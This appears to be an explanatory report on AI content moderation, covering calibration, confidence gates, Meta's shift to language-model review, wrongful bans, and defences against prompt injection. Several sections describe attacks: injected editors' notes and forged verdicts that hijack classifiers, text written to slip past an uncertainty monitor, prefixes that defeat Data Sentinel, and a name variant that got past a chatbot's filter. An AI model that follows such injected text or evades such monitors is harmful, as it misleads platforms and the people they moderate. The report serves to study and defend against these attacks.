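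Typed decision models seem to be better calibrated. *JEV versus LLMs* pointed out that TypeSafe publishes no calibration figures, but outside researchers have since produced some. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a median ECE of 0.028 over 22 datasets, none of which involved an attacker. The mean was 0.061, so calibration was much worse on a few datasets. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22.

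The two open-weight models in the same comparison were less well calibrated. Qwen3.8-27B had an ECE of 0.063 on its pooled Choice answers. The small model Gemma-4-E4B had an ECE of 0.208. Its top probability averaged 0.936, but its accuracy was only 72.8%.

Jev did worse on yes/no questions about which of 28 emotions a text expressed, with an ECE of 0.168. It answers each question separately, without the information that usually only one or two emotions apply, and it answered yes too readily. The same problem could occur with a moderation policy that uses a separate yes/no question for each of many hazards.

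These studies can only check whether probabilities are right on average. If Jev gives a post a 0.84 probability of breaking a rule, the post's true label is either yes or no, which can't show whether 0.84 was right. Two other studies avoid this problem by using questions whose exact probability can be calculated from the stated facts, just as the chance of drawing a red ball can be calculated from the contents of a bag.

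*Probability Contracts* (2026) gives an example in which the exact probability is 220/317, or about 0.69. Jev returned 0.84 when asked a yes/no question and 0.97 when asked to choose between two options. The study assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and 0.10 to deferring, so deferring has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of being wrong is above 10%. The developer's choice of question type would therefore have decided whether a person saw the case. The software would correctly defer at 0.84, but at 0.97 it would answer, with an expected penalty of about 0.31 instead of 0.10.

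Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, also found problems with the Choice format. He argues that Jev's answers look as if the model gave some probability to a third value, "I don't know", and then suppressed it. For example, a model that puts 0.45 on true, 0.05 on false and 0.50 on unknown would report 0.90 for true after dropping the third value and rescaling the other two. Estimating the missing probability and restoring it raised the median accuracy score of the Choice answers from 0.771 to 0.978. His explanation fits the outputs well, but the mechanism may be different.

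A model with a median ECE of 0.028 can still return 0.97 for an event with a probability of 0.69. Its ECE is probably low because most benchmark questions have a clear answer, and high confidence is usually right for those. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on borderline cases, which a review queue exists to catch.

### Rare attacks barely affect the average

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three classifiers that look for prompt injections: ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. For each, he set a threshold that flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while he changed the kind of text.

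He gives a short proof that expected calibration error (ECE) can stay low even when a detector confidently passes dangerous attacks. If the detector confidently passes m attacks among N inputs, each adds at most 1/N to the ECE, so together they add at most m/N. Ten such attacks in 10,000 inputs add at most 0.001, however harmful they are.

For example, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062, which looks acceptable, on documents containing scams or misinformation (60 attacks and 778 harmless documents). When Biswas computed the error on the attacks alone, it was 0.907, because the detector gave them an average attack probability of only about 0.09.

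The 0.907 is not quite evidence of bad calibration. A detector that gave all of these documents a probability of 60/838, or 0.07, would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its error on the attacks would be 0.93 and its scores would be useless for telling attacks from other documents. The example does support Biswas's practical conclusion that a low ECE does not prove a detector is safe to use.

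Biswas's headline result is weaker than it looks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detectors' confidence about the attacks they missed was at least 0.99 in every test. But an attack counted as missed only if its attack probability was below the threshold, and his thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the confidence on any missed attack had to be above 0.97.

ProtectAI's detector gave a harmlessly worded injected instruction an attack probability of 0.007 when it was surrounded by coherent, ordinary text, and 0.600 when it was surrounded by meaningless filler of the same length. The ordinary text evidently lowered the score, which matters for moderation because classifiers often see injections in such text.

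Biswas also tested a small Qwen model as an LLM judge on documents, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to change a model's behaviour. The judge usually scored these attacks higher than the harmless documents (AUROC 0.909), but at the fixed threshold it missed 80.5% of them. The threshold had been set on standalone prompts, and the judge tended to give documents lower scores. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, well below the intended 1%, so the developer could have lowered the threshold to catch more attacks. Setting the threshold on similar documents would fix this mismatch, but it doesn't always prevent missed attacks.

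### The confidence gate

A confidence gate sends verdicts below a confidence threshold to review. Yao and colleagues tested one on their news classifiers, setting the threshold using the same kind of articles the gate would later screen.

They measured uncertainty as 1 − p_max, where p_max is the probability of the chosen label. To set the threshold, they sent each system 100 clean articles, sorted the uncertainty scores from smallest to largest, and took the score at position

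k = ⌈0.95 · (n − 1)⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 100, 0.95 · 99 is 94.05, which rounds up to 95, so k is 96. An article raises an alarm if its uncertainty is above the 96th smallest score. Only four of the 100 scores can be above it, so at most four clean articles raise an alarm. The aim was to keep false alarms at 5% or less, since each one costs a reviewer's time.

In the main comparison, which pooled all the kinds of injected text, uncertainty looked like a promising signal of hijacking. It ranked hijacked answers above clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on four of the five systems. On the fifth, open-bosun, which was hijacked most often, the AUROC was 0.55, close to chance.

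But the gate stopped fewer than half of the hijacks from the fake editors' note. The results for the three systems that Yao and colleagues reached through a provider's interface were these:

| System | Articles hijacked | Hijacks the gate missed | Articles hijacked and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60% | 67% | 40% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 14% |

On the other two systems, which ran locally, the gate missed 87% to 97% of the hijacks.

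A made-up example shows how an uncertainty score can rank hijacks well but detect them poorly. Suppose 90 of the 100 clean articles have an uncertainty of 0.01 or less, and the other ten range from 0.25 to 0.50, with the 96th smallest at 0.35. Every hijack has an uncertainty of 0.20. Each hijack is then more uncertain than 90 of the 100 clean articles, so the AUROC is 0.90. But no hijack reaches the gate's threshold of 0.35, so the gate stops none of them. To catch them, the developer would have to lower the threshold below 0.20, which would raise false alarms from 4% of clean articles to 10%.

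The real systems behaved much like this. They gave most clean articles a top probability near 1, so a hijacked article with a slightly lower top probability ranked as more uncertain. The few articles that were hard to classify set the threshold, which fell at a top probability of 0.62 to 0.70. The sports article that GPT-6 Luna filed under World with a probability of 0.80 was above that range, so it would have passed.

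The percentages are rough. For a single system, the margin of error on the missed share runs from as low as 21% to as high as 100%, partly because the threshold depends on a few articles. Yao and colleagues also had not planned in advance to measure the missed share. Still, in four runs with different articles and thresholds, the gate missed between 42% and 76% of these hijacks on the same three systems, so the general finding is probably sound.

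When Yao and colleagues wrote the injected text with the monitor in mind, the gate missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks on these three systems.

Uncertainty was also a worse signal of an attack on the harder task. Its AUROC was 0.81 to 1.00 on the encyclopedia entries and 0.44 to 0.75 on the forum questions. The systems were often unsure about clean questions, so uncertainty was weaker evidence of an attack. Moderating borderline speech is probably more like answering the forum questions.

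### Asking twice

Another possible check is to ask the same model a second question and look for a contradiction. After a system had chosen a topic, Yao and colleagues asked it a yes/no question about that topic and compared the two probabilities. The size of the disagreement was never detectably better than plain uncertainty at finding hijacked news articles, though it was better for one system on the forum questions. Injected text that changes the first answer tends to change the second too, as it did with the sports article.

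A second model can make the same error as the first because it reads the same injected text. When Yao and colleagues gave attacked articles to another of the three systems, it chose the same wrong label in 99% to 100% of hijacks. Rewording the question and shuffling the options for the original model worked no better as a check.

These checks covered only the text written with the monitor in mind. A second model would probably help more against the plain note than against that text. The plain note hijacked 60% of articles on GPT-6 Luna and 27% on Kimi-K3, so Kimi-K3 shared fewer than half of GPT-6 Luna's errors, though GPT-6 Luna may have made every error that Kimi-K3 made.

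Requiring two answers to agree also creates false alarms. On GPT-6 Luna, the two wordings of the question produced different labels for 7% of clean articles, which exceeded the 5% limit even before the confidence check.

An injection detector may be a more useful second check than another general-purpose model. When Biswas added a sentence addressed to the judge to about 210 malicious inputs, the Qwen judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate fell from 56% to 4%, because the sentence looked like the injections it was trained to detect. An attacker who knows about both checks would have to influence the judge without triggering the detector. This is harder but not impossible, since Biswas also showed that a program could rewrite injections as innocuous prose that the detectors missed.

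### Where low confidence did catch the errors

The best result for a confidence gate comes from the moderation tests by Li and colleagues. They assumed that a platform sends any verdict to a person if Jev's confidence in its severity score is below 0.7. They then looked at the request that asked only for a general explanation to put on a teaching slide.

Of the 19 harmful requests that Jev treated more leniently under this attack, seven passed. Jev's confidence was low on all seven, so the gate would have sent them to a reviewer. Only one of the 19 kept a confidence of at least 0.7, and it was already going to review.

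Seven cases are too few to rule out confident escapes. If as many as a third of such escapes were confident, a run of seven without one would still happen about 6% of the time. The seven cases also don't show how many harmless messages would fall below 0.7 and trigger the gate needlessly. Li and colleagues could not run the same test on the LLM judges, because the judges returned only stated confidence.

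A gate can send unsure verdicts to a slower model instead of a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), as Yao and colleagues summarise it, does this and accepts Jev's confident verdicts as they are. This keeps most of Jev's speed and could correct many ordinary errors. Like any gate, though, it misses confident errors, because they never reach the slower model. An attacked text that does reach the slower model may mislead it too.

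Yao and colleagues also describe two studies with results between theirs and Li's or worse than both. In *JevAdvBench*, the software acted only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. The model answered all the questions correctly and confidently without an attack, but 13.8% of attacked requests led to a wrong automatic action. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested open-weight typed models that decide what an AI agent may do. The attack got harmful actions through 60.1% of the time on average. A gate that sent 5% of clean traffic to review reduced this only to 56.7%, because the models were no less confident in the reversed decisions than in the original ones.

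The kind of attack probably explains much of the difference between these results. The teaching-slide sentence left the harmful request in place and added a milder question about it. Jev's input then contained evidence for both high and low severity, so low confidence was reasonable. The fake editors' note supplied a complete answer from an apparent authority, so a model that accepted it would have little basis for low confidence. The attackers' aims also matter, since Li and colleagues wrote their sentence to lower the severity score and did nothing to keep Jev's confidence high.

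The task may also have contributed. A request passed moderation only if all four hazard probabilities were below 0.35, so if it had triggered more than one hazard, the attack had to lower each of them, whereas an attack on a news article only had to produce one new label.

The gates were not equally strict. Yao and colleagues limited false alarms to 5%, which put their thresholds at a top probability of 0.62 to 0.70. Jev's confidence for a Choice with four options reaches 0.7 only at a top probability of 0.775. In another of Yao and colleagues' runs, the median hijack from the plain note had a top probability of 0.68 to 0.77, so a gate at 0.775 would have stopped at least half of them but raised more false alarms. The comparison is loose, because Jev calculates confidence differently for a severity score.

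Li and colleagues measured confident escapes for this one attack on moderation. The closest match in their study to the fake editors' note is the pair of forged verdicts that got 18 phishing emails past Jev. An email has only two possible labels, so Jev's confidence in "legitimate" reaches 0.7 when the probability of that label is 0.85. It is still unknown whether Jev's confidence was above or below 0.7 for those 18 emails, and that information matters more for judging the gate than the seven requests do.

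## When automated decisions went wrong

A confidence gate leaves most decisions to the software, so the number of wrong actions depends heavily on how much harmless material the classifier processes. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts, and 1 in 1,000 breaks its rules. The classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
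| Harmless posts | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flags are right, or about 8%. If π is the share of posts that break the rules, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Catching every violation would raise the share of correct flags to only 9%. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09% to make half of the flags correct.

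The same classifier does far better on posts that users have reported. If one reported post in ten breaks the rules, 1,000 reports produce 90 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, so 91% of the flags are right. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the company states which posts it tested.

Human review also raises the share of flags that are correct. Suppose reviewers check every flag from the 10 million posts and judge 95% of them correctly, whatever the classifier decided. They confirm 8,550 of the correct flags and 4,995 of the wrong ones, so 63% of the confirmed flags are correct. At a minute per post, this takes about 1,800 hours. Running the flagged posts through the same model again is much cheaper, but the model will repeat most of its mistakes.

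### Meta's claim of fewer mistakes

Meta has used AI to find extremist and violent posts since 2017, according to the Arab48 news report *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). It also paid people at outside firms such as Accenture to review posts. In May 2025, the company wrote in a quarterly report that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025).

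Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside reviewers. It would use each system only after seeing it consistently beat the current methods. The announcement doesn't describe the technology, but Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models.

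The Financial Times later reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the newspaper's findings. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the same proportions. The Financial Times expected Meta to save billions of dollars a year, but the company disputes that cost is the reason for the change and cites quality instead.

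In Meta's own tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more real violations. If these figures are right, they are a good argument for using the models, since people also make many mistakes and reviewing violent posts is miserable work. But nobody outside Meta has verified the tests. Infobae's Spanish-language report *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no description of how Meta ran them, what it counted as an error or which languages it included.

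The figures are also relative, so they don't show how often the models or the people are wrong. Suppose the classifier in the example performed as well as Meta's human reviewers, and "errors" meant wrongful flags. A system with 13% fewer errors would wrongly flag 86,913 posts instead of 99,900. Catching 10% more violations would raise the correct flags from 9,000 to 9,900. Both of Meta's figures would then be accurate, but only about 10% of the system's flags would be right, compared with 8% before.

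Total errors can rise even when the error rate falls. If each decision is 13% less likely to be wrong, total errors rise once the company makes more than about 15% more decisions, because 1 / 0.87 is about 1.15. This could reconcile Meta's figures with what its employees report.

Averages also hide differences between categories. Meta's March announcement includes early results for adult sexual solicitation, where the new systems caught twice as much violating content as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the two sets of tests were comparable, the overall reduction of 13% suggests that the systems did much less well in some other categories, and perhaps worse than people. Meta also reports 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and a 7% drop in views of ads with scams and other serious violations. These results are useful, but they cover scams and other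 clear abuse, and offer little evidence about satire or political speech.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2018 to review its moderation decisions independently, replied within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the board's co-chairs, accepted that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also warned of bias, hallucinations and trouble with sarcasm, and urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

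### What employees and outside monitors reported

Several Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026, on condition of anonymity, that the company's automated moderation systems often misread context, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. Because the systems work much faster than people, each failure reaches more users. One employee described the remaining moderation groups as "skeleton teams". Layoffs had cut some of them by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), an English summary of the newspaper's report.

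These accounts are first-hand, but they come from a few people and include no error rates. The employees also can't always tell which system made a mistake. Arab48 reports that Meta combines language models with older filtering and ranking algorithms, and that thousands of constantly changing factors affect the outcome, so even staff find some decisions very hard to trace. Some employees suspected that political considerations influenced the algorithms, which Meta denies, but they conceded that their suspicion was hard to verify.

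Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae attributes 514 of them to Meta, though some reports attribute all of them to the company. The group recorded 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, so the monthly rate there rose almost fivefold. Some of that increase may be due to better reporting, because a group that becomes known for collecting complaints will receive more of them. The count also doesn't establish that every removal was wrong or that AI was responsible for it.

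More troubling, the group documented a response in only 98 of the 296 cases in which someone reported an appeal, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of those responses. Meta may have answered some of the others, but these users had taken the trouble to contact an outside group, so many would probably have mentioned an answer.

### The account bans

*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several cases of wrongful bans that The New York Times reported in July 2026. One case involved Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. They had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal with the words "You cannot request another review of this decision."

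Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier may have labelled it correctly, and the mistake was to hold Rodney responsible. A better classifier of images or text would not have prevented that mistake, because someone had to check who controlled the accounts.

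Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper contacted the company. Meta also restored an influencer's account, banned it days later for a copyright violation and restored it again.

Meta told the newspaper that its older tools had banned all five accounts. If that is true, these cases are not evidence about the accuracy of its new language-model systems. They do show that the appeals process failed to correct serious errors. Over 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

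Meta had said in March that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. According to Infobae, its published policy goes further and leaves the final decision on these appeals to human experts. Constantin describes Hanson's rejection as automated. Even when a policy reserves the final decision for humans, most people may not get a human decision if they have no way to reach the final stage.

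The March announcement also introduced an AI support assistant, which typically answers in under five seconds and can show users why Meta removed their content and how to appeal. This may help people who have misunderstood a rule, but it doesn't give anyone a second judgment on the ban. It also gives attackers another route. Constantin reports that in May, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

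### The Oversight Board's findings

In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board examined a permanent account ban for the first time. Meta referred the case after permanently banning an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The board upheld the ban on 4 June 2026.

The board was much less satisfied with the process. Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly. The journalist got a review only because she knew people at the company, and the first of two reviews dealt with a sexual insult but not with the threats. In the board's view, a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. Rodney's false positive and the journalist's false negatives were therefore corrected in much the same way, through someone's unusual access to Meta's staff, which a platform cannot offer to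 everyone.

The case drew over 750 eligible public comments, mostly from people who had lost accounts and did not understand why or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they had been banned for child exploitation content although they had never posted anything like it. Others complained that Meta had denied their appeals within moments. The board calls these experiences anecdotal, and people with a grievance are more likely to write, so the comments don't show what share of bans are wrong. But if Meta denied an appeal within moments, probably nobody read it, whether or not the ban was justified.

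The board's main point about appeals is that an appeal is ineffective if it sends the decision back through the same automated process with the same inputs. A second run of the same model tends to reproduce the first verdict, and when the verdict does change, the change may be random. An effective appeal needs either new evidence or a reviewer who makes different mistakes from the model's.

The board therefore wants users to be able to see the policy they supposedly broke and give written reasons for their appeal. It accepts that AI can help assess these reasons, but wants companies to prioritise human review for borderline cases. Written reasons raise the problem that Lu and colleagues measured, where a wrong argument overturned many correct verdicts. If an appeal consists only of a model reading the user's argument, it could reduce wrongful bans but increase wrongful reinstatements.

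Meta bans accounts that accumulate enough strikes for ordinary violations, and each strike expires after a year. It can also ban an account permanently after a single post if it considers the violation egregious, as with child exploitation content or credible threats. A false positive under the strike system may lead only to a removed post and a warning, but under the single-violation rule the user can lose the whole account, so the same error rate does far more damage.

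Instagram has few penalties between these two outcomes. Meta told the board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking content rules and only stops them from broadcasting live for a time. Only users with over 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many never do. Meta had restricted the banned account in this way ten times. The board suggests a temporary read-only mode, which would presumably also make mistakes easier to undo.

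Even Meta's written rules were inconsistent. One page listed a 30-day block on creating content after five strikes, and another listed it after ten. The board could not require Meta to fix this, because the case was a pilot and the decision contains no formal recommendations. It also could not hear the other users' complaints, because its charter gave it no authority over their account bans.

### The autumn elections

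On Saturday 17 October 2026, Meta deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a movement that organises protests against President Trump. Nationwide protests were due that weekend, and the midterm elections were less than three weeks away. Meta apologised two days later and blamed automated systems that react to very frequent posts, shares or comments, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026).

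The explanation then changed. In a statement quoted in The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the company's engineers had found the spike was mainly in the account's "reading" behaviour. The movement's social media team had been using a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, to search for keywords and hashtags. Meta's security system classified the rapid reading as bot activity.

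The language model involved was on the user's side, and nothing suggests that one misread a post or made the decision to suspend the account. The system reacted to a pattern of activity, and may have correctly detected that software was operating the account at that speed. The mistake was to treat this as a reason to suspend a real organisation.

An automated review caught the error in under an hour, according to Stone, but further procedures kept the administrators locked out for four hours, UA.News' *No Kings says Meta does not plan to change policy* reports, citing Ars Technica. The automated check was probably faster than a human appeal would have been. The lockout was short compared with Hanson's week, but it fell during a campaign to encourage early voting. Ars Technica found no evidence that the Trump administration had asked for the suspension or that employees had acted for political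 reasons.

Meta's cross-check programme gives prominent accounts additional human review before Meta acts against them. The Oversight Board thought that No Kings should have been in the programme, and that this would probably have prevented the error. This seems right, but cross-check can protect only the accounts that Meta has thought to include, so it would not have helped a teacher in Portugal unless she had been listed too.

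In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of suppressing his content to help his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied favouring either side but admitted several faults, which Exame's *Meta admite que IA liberou geração de propaganda sobre Flávio* (2026) lists:

| Date | What happened | Cause, according to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Meta disabled the ad account of Lula's campaign for just over an hour | An anti-fraud review took an ad for an attempt to pose as a government social programme |
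| 7 October | View counts for short videos froze, fell to zero or were wrong for about five hours | A global counting fault that affected creators in over 100 countries |
| 9 October | Advertisers could not turn existing Instagram posts into ads | A code update, which Meta reversed early the next day |
| 14 October (date of repair) | Meta's chatbot made campaign images that it should have refused to make | A filter blocked the candidates' usual names but missed a first name combined with a ballot number |

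Only the first of these is clearly a wrong moderation verdict, and Meta has not attributed it to a language model. The case was hard for any classifier that looks mainly at the ad, because a sitting president's campaign and a fraudster posing as one both have good reason to advertise government programmes. The difference is who placed the ad, which Meta could check. The Oversight Board called the incident a failure and said Meta should have escalated it to an internal team of specialists.

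As is common with keyword lists, users could get around the chatbot's filter by changing how they wrote a name. It recognised "Lula" and "Flávio Bolsonaro", but not "Luiz" or "Flávio" followed by the candidate's ballot number. This somewhat weakens the claim of deliberate bias, though users who asked for "Lula" and "Flávio" would have seen unequal results.

Meta's systems also made the opposite error. In *Brazil* (2026), Amnesty International describes submitting 15 ads in Brazilian Portuguese to Facebook before the election to test its review. Facebook approved over half of the disinformation ads, and Amnesty made sure that none went live. The sample is small, and we can't tell from the result what kind of model reviewed the ads. But within a few weeks, Meta missed false election ads and blocked a genuine one. If the same classifier made both errors, moving its threshold would have reduced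 one kind only by increasing the other.

Meta attributed most of the account removals in Brazil to court orders or electoral rules, Arab48 reports. An outside observer who sees only that an account has disappeared can't distinguish these removals from a classifier's mistakes.

The Oversight Board made a similar complaint about Meta's statistics. After Brazil's 2022 election, it had asked the company for a measurable way to judge its election work. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the board objected in a statement that Meta regularly publishes numbers such as how many ads it has archived or accounts it has removed, but no measure that would expose significant failures. A count of removals rises both when a system gets better at finding violations and when it removes more by mistake.

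### Discord's missing human check

A bug in the safety systems of Discord, a chat platform, may have led to around 8,200 wrongful bans from May to July 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*). The failure was purely procedural. The system compared images with a collection of known ones, and a person was supposed to review each match before Discord banned anyone, but the bug skipped that step.

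The Discord case is relevant because a language-model classifier with human review depends on the same kind of ordinary code to deliver cases to reviewers. It provides no evidence about hallucination or prompt injection, since image matching involves no policy prompt or written rationale. Human review was the right safeguard, but it did nothing for weeks. A company that relies on it has to monitor whether reviews are taking place, for example by comparing the number of bans with the number of recorded reviewer decisions.

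### Grants sorted with ChatGPT

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency reportedly gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion. An engineer at the department had also written the program that labelled the Veterans Affairs contracts. The use of ChatGPT came to light through court filings, after scholarly societies sued over the cancelled grants.

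It is hard to say how many of the labels were hallucinations, because nearly any project about a minority's history relates to diversity in some sense, and "yes" can be a correct answer to such a broad question. The larger mistake was to treat that answer as a reason to cancel a grant. A model given only a short description also cannot assess a project's merit, because the description leaves out most of the application. A lawsuit could begin only after the money stopped, but a specialist could have read the full application and assessed the project before then.

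## Safeguards outside the classifier

An external safeguard is a check that does not depend on the classifier's output being right, such as having a specialist read the full application before anyone cancels a grant. External safeguards usually take staff time, so developers tend to start with measures in or around the model. Those measures stop many crude attacks, but a determined attacker can often get past them, and they do little to reduce errors on ordinary text.

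### Defences in and around the model

The simplest defence is to mark the post as data. In a method called Spotlighting, the developer separates the policy from the post with special delimiters and tells the model which side to take instructions from. Prompt sandwiching repeats the developer's question after the post, so that the question comes last. Neither method stops a false statement in the post from misleading the model, because both guard only against instructions.

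Developers can also train the model to rank its sources. An instruction hierarchy puts the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from web pages and tools. Training includes conflicts between these sources and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. StruQ reserves certain delimiters for the data and fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to such examples and trains the model to prefer the answer that follows the developer's instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

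A separate detector can check for injections before the classifier runs. Li and colleagues tested two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on tool outputs with hidden instructions. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have flagged none of them, so they lowered the threshold until it flagged 4% to 5% of clean outputs. The larger version then caught 64% of the injections and the smaller one 11%. Jev and the five LLM judges caught 95% to 98% with no false alarms, so asking a general model about injection may work better than using a small specialised detector.

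Another option is a classifier that doesn't follow instructions, such as an older model trained only to sort text. It processes a command to ignore the policy like any other text. But its label still depends on the words in the submission, and spammers were padding messages with innocent words long before language models existed. The small NLI encoder that Yao and colleagues tested was not trained to follow instructions, yet their injected texts still hijacked 30% of its verdicts. Jev also ignored nearly all commands, but forged verdicts got up to 29% of flagged phishing emails past it.

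OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a software-security foundation, recommends limiting how often each user can query a model, because many attacks depend on trial and error. It also recommends an overall cap, since an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. Neither limit stops someone who develops an attack on a different model. Hu and colleagues showed this when edits found against Jev also worked on eight other models. The guide's advice to hide confidence scores seems less useful here, because Li and colleagues' search succeeded about as often without them. OWASP gives no measurements for any of these controls.

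### Test results for current models

Developers now publish figures for how well their models resist injected text. In OpenAI's tests, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% when the user typed the attack and 3.77% when it arrived through a web page, file or tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a large improvement on these indirect attacks. The security company Gray Swan runs a similar test, which counts an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts works. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the results for two of Anthropic's models.

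| Model | OpenAI's indirect attacks, per query | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

The Gray Swan figures are more informative than OpenAI's own test, which uses attacks from GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI trained Astra against. The two companies may not have used the same set of Gray Swan attacks, so comparing Astra with Opus 5 is risky. In a separate test, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios.

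The success rate of prompt injection also depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. If each attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached about 95% after 15 attempts. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others nearly impossible. VentureBeat also reports that safeguards cut the single-attempt success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding tests of Opus 4.8.

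All of these tests involve agents, and an attack usually counts as successful if the agent does something harmful, such as leaking data. An attack on a classifier can succeed with just a false claim. The fake editors' note made no request, yet it hijacked GPT-6 Luna's classification of 60% of news articles. Luna is a smaller model than Astra, which may explain part of the gap, but training a model to ignore commands in untrusted text doesn't necessarily teach it to doubt the claims there. A platform should test how injections affect its classifier's labels before relying on a model's score from agent tests.

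### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, usually in tests with a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using a program that wrote attacks, scored the results and used the scores to write better ones. In a separate competition, over 500 people wrote attacks by hand. Attacks on most of the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

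| Defence | Original or fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor detectors | – | above 90% |
| PIGuard detector | – | 71% |

The attack on StruQ worked in every case, typically by imitating the developer's messages. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style can affect which source a model attributes it to more than its tags do. The detectors failed because many successful attack texts looked like ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also have flagged many honest notes.

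The result closest to moderation is for a defence called Data Sentinel, which asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the submission that follows. If the model repeats the key, the submission counts as safe. Nasr and colleagues used it to protect models that classified text by sentiment or as spam, and searched for prefixes that would make each model do the other's task. The prefixes got past the check every time, and the models did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. One prefix redefined the labels, so the output still looked like a normal answer.

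These are worst-case results, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power and often access to scores or details of the defence. Someone trying to sneak one post past a forum has much less. The researchers accept that detectors are still worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks. The models were also older than Astra and Opus 5. But a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of safety when the attacker can earn money by trying again. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

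### Limiting what a verdict can trigger

Developers can reduce the damage from a classifier's errors by limiting what its verdicts can trigger. A forum's code might let a "violation" verdict hide a post but never delete an account. An insurer's code might let an "approve" verdict pay claims only up to €500, so a submission that hijacks the classifier can't cost the insurer more than that.

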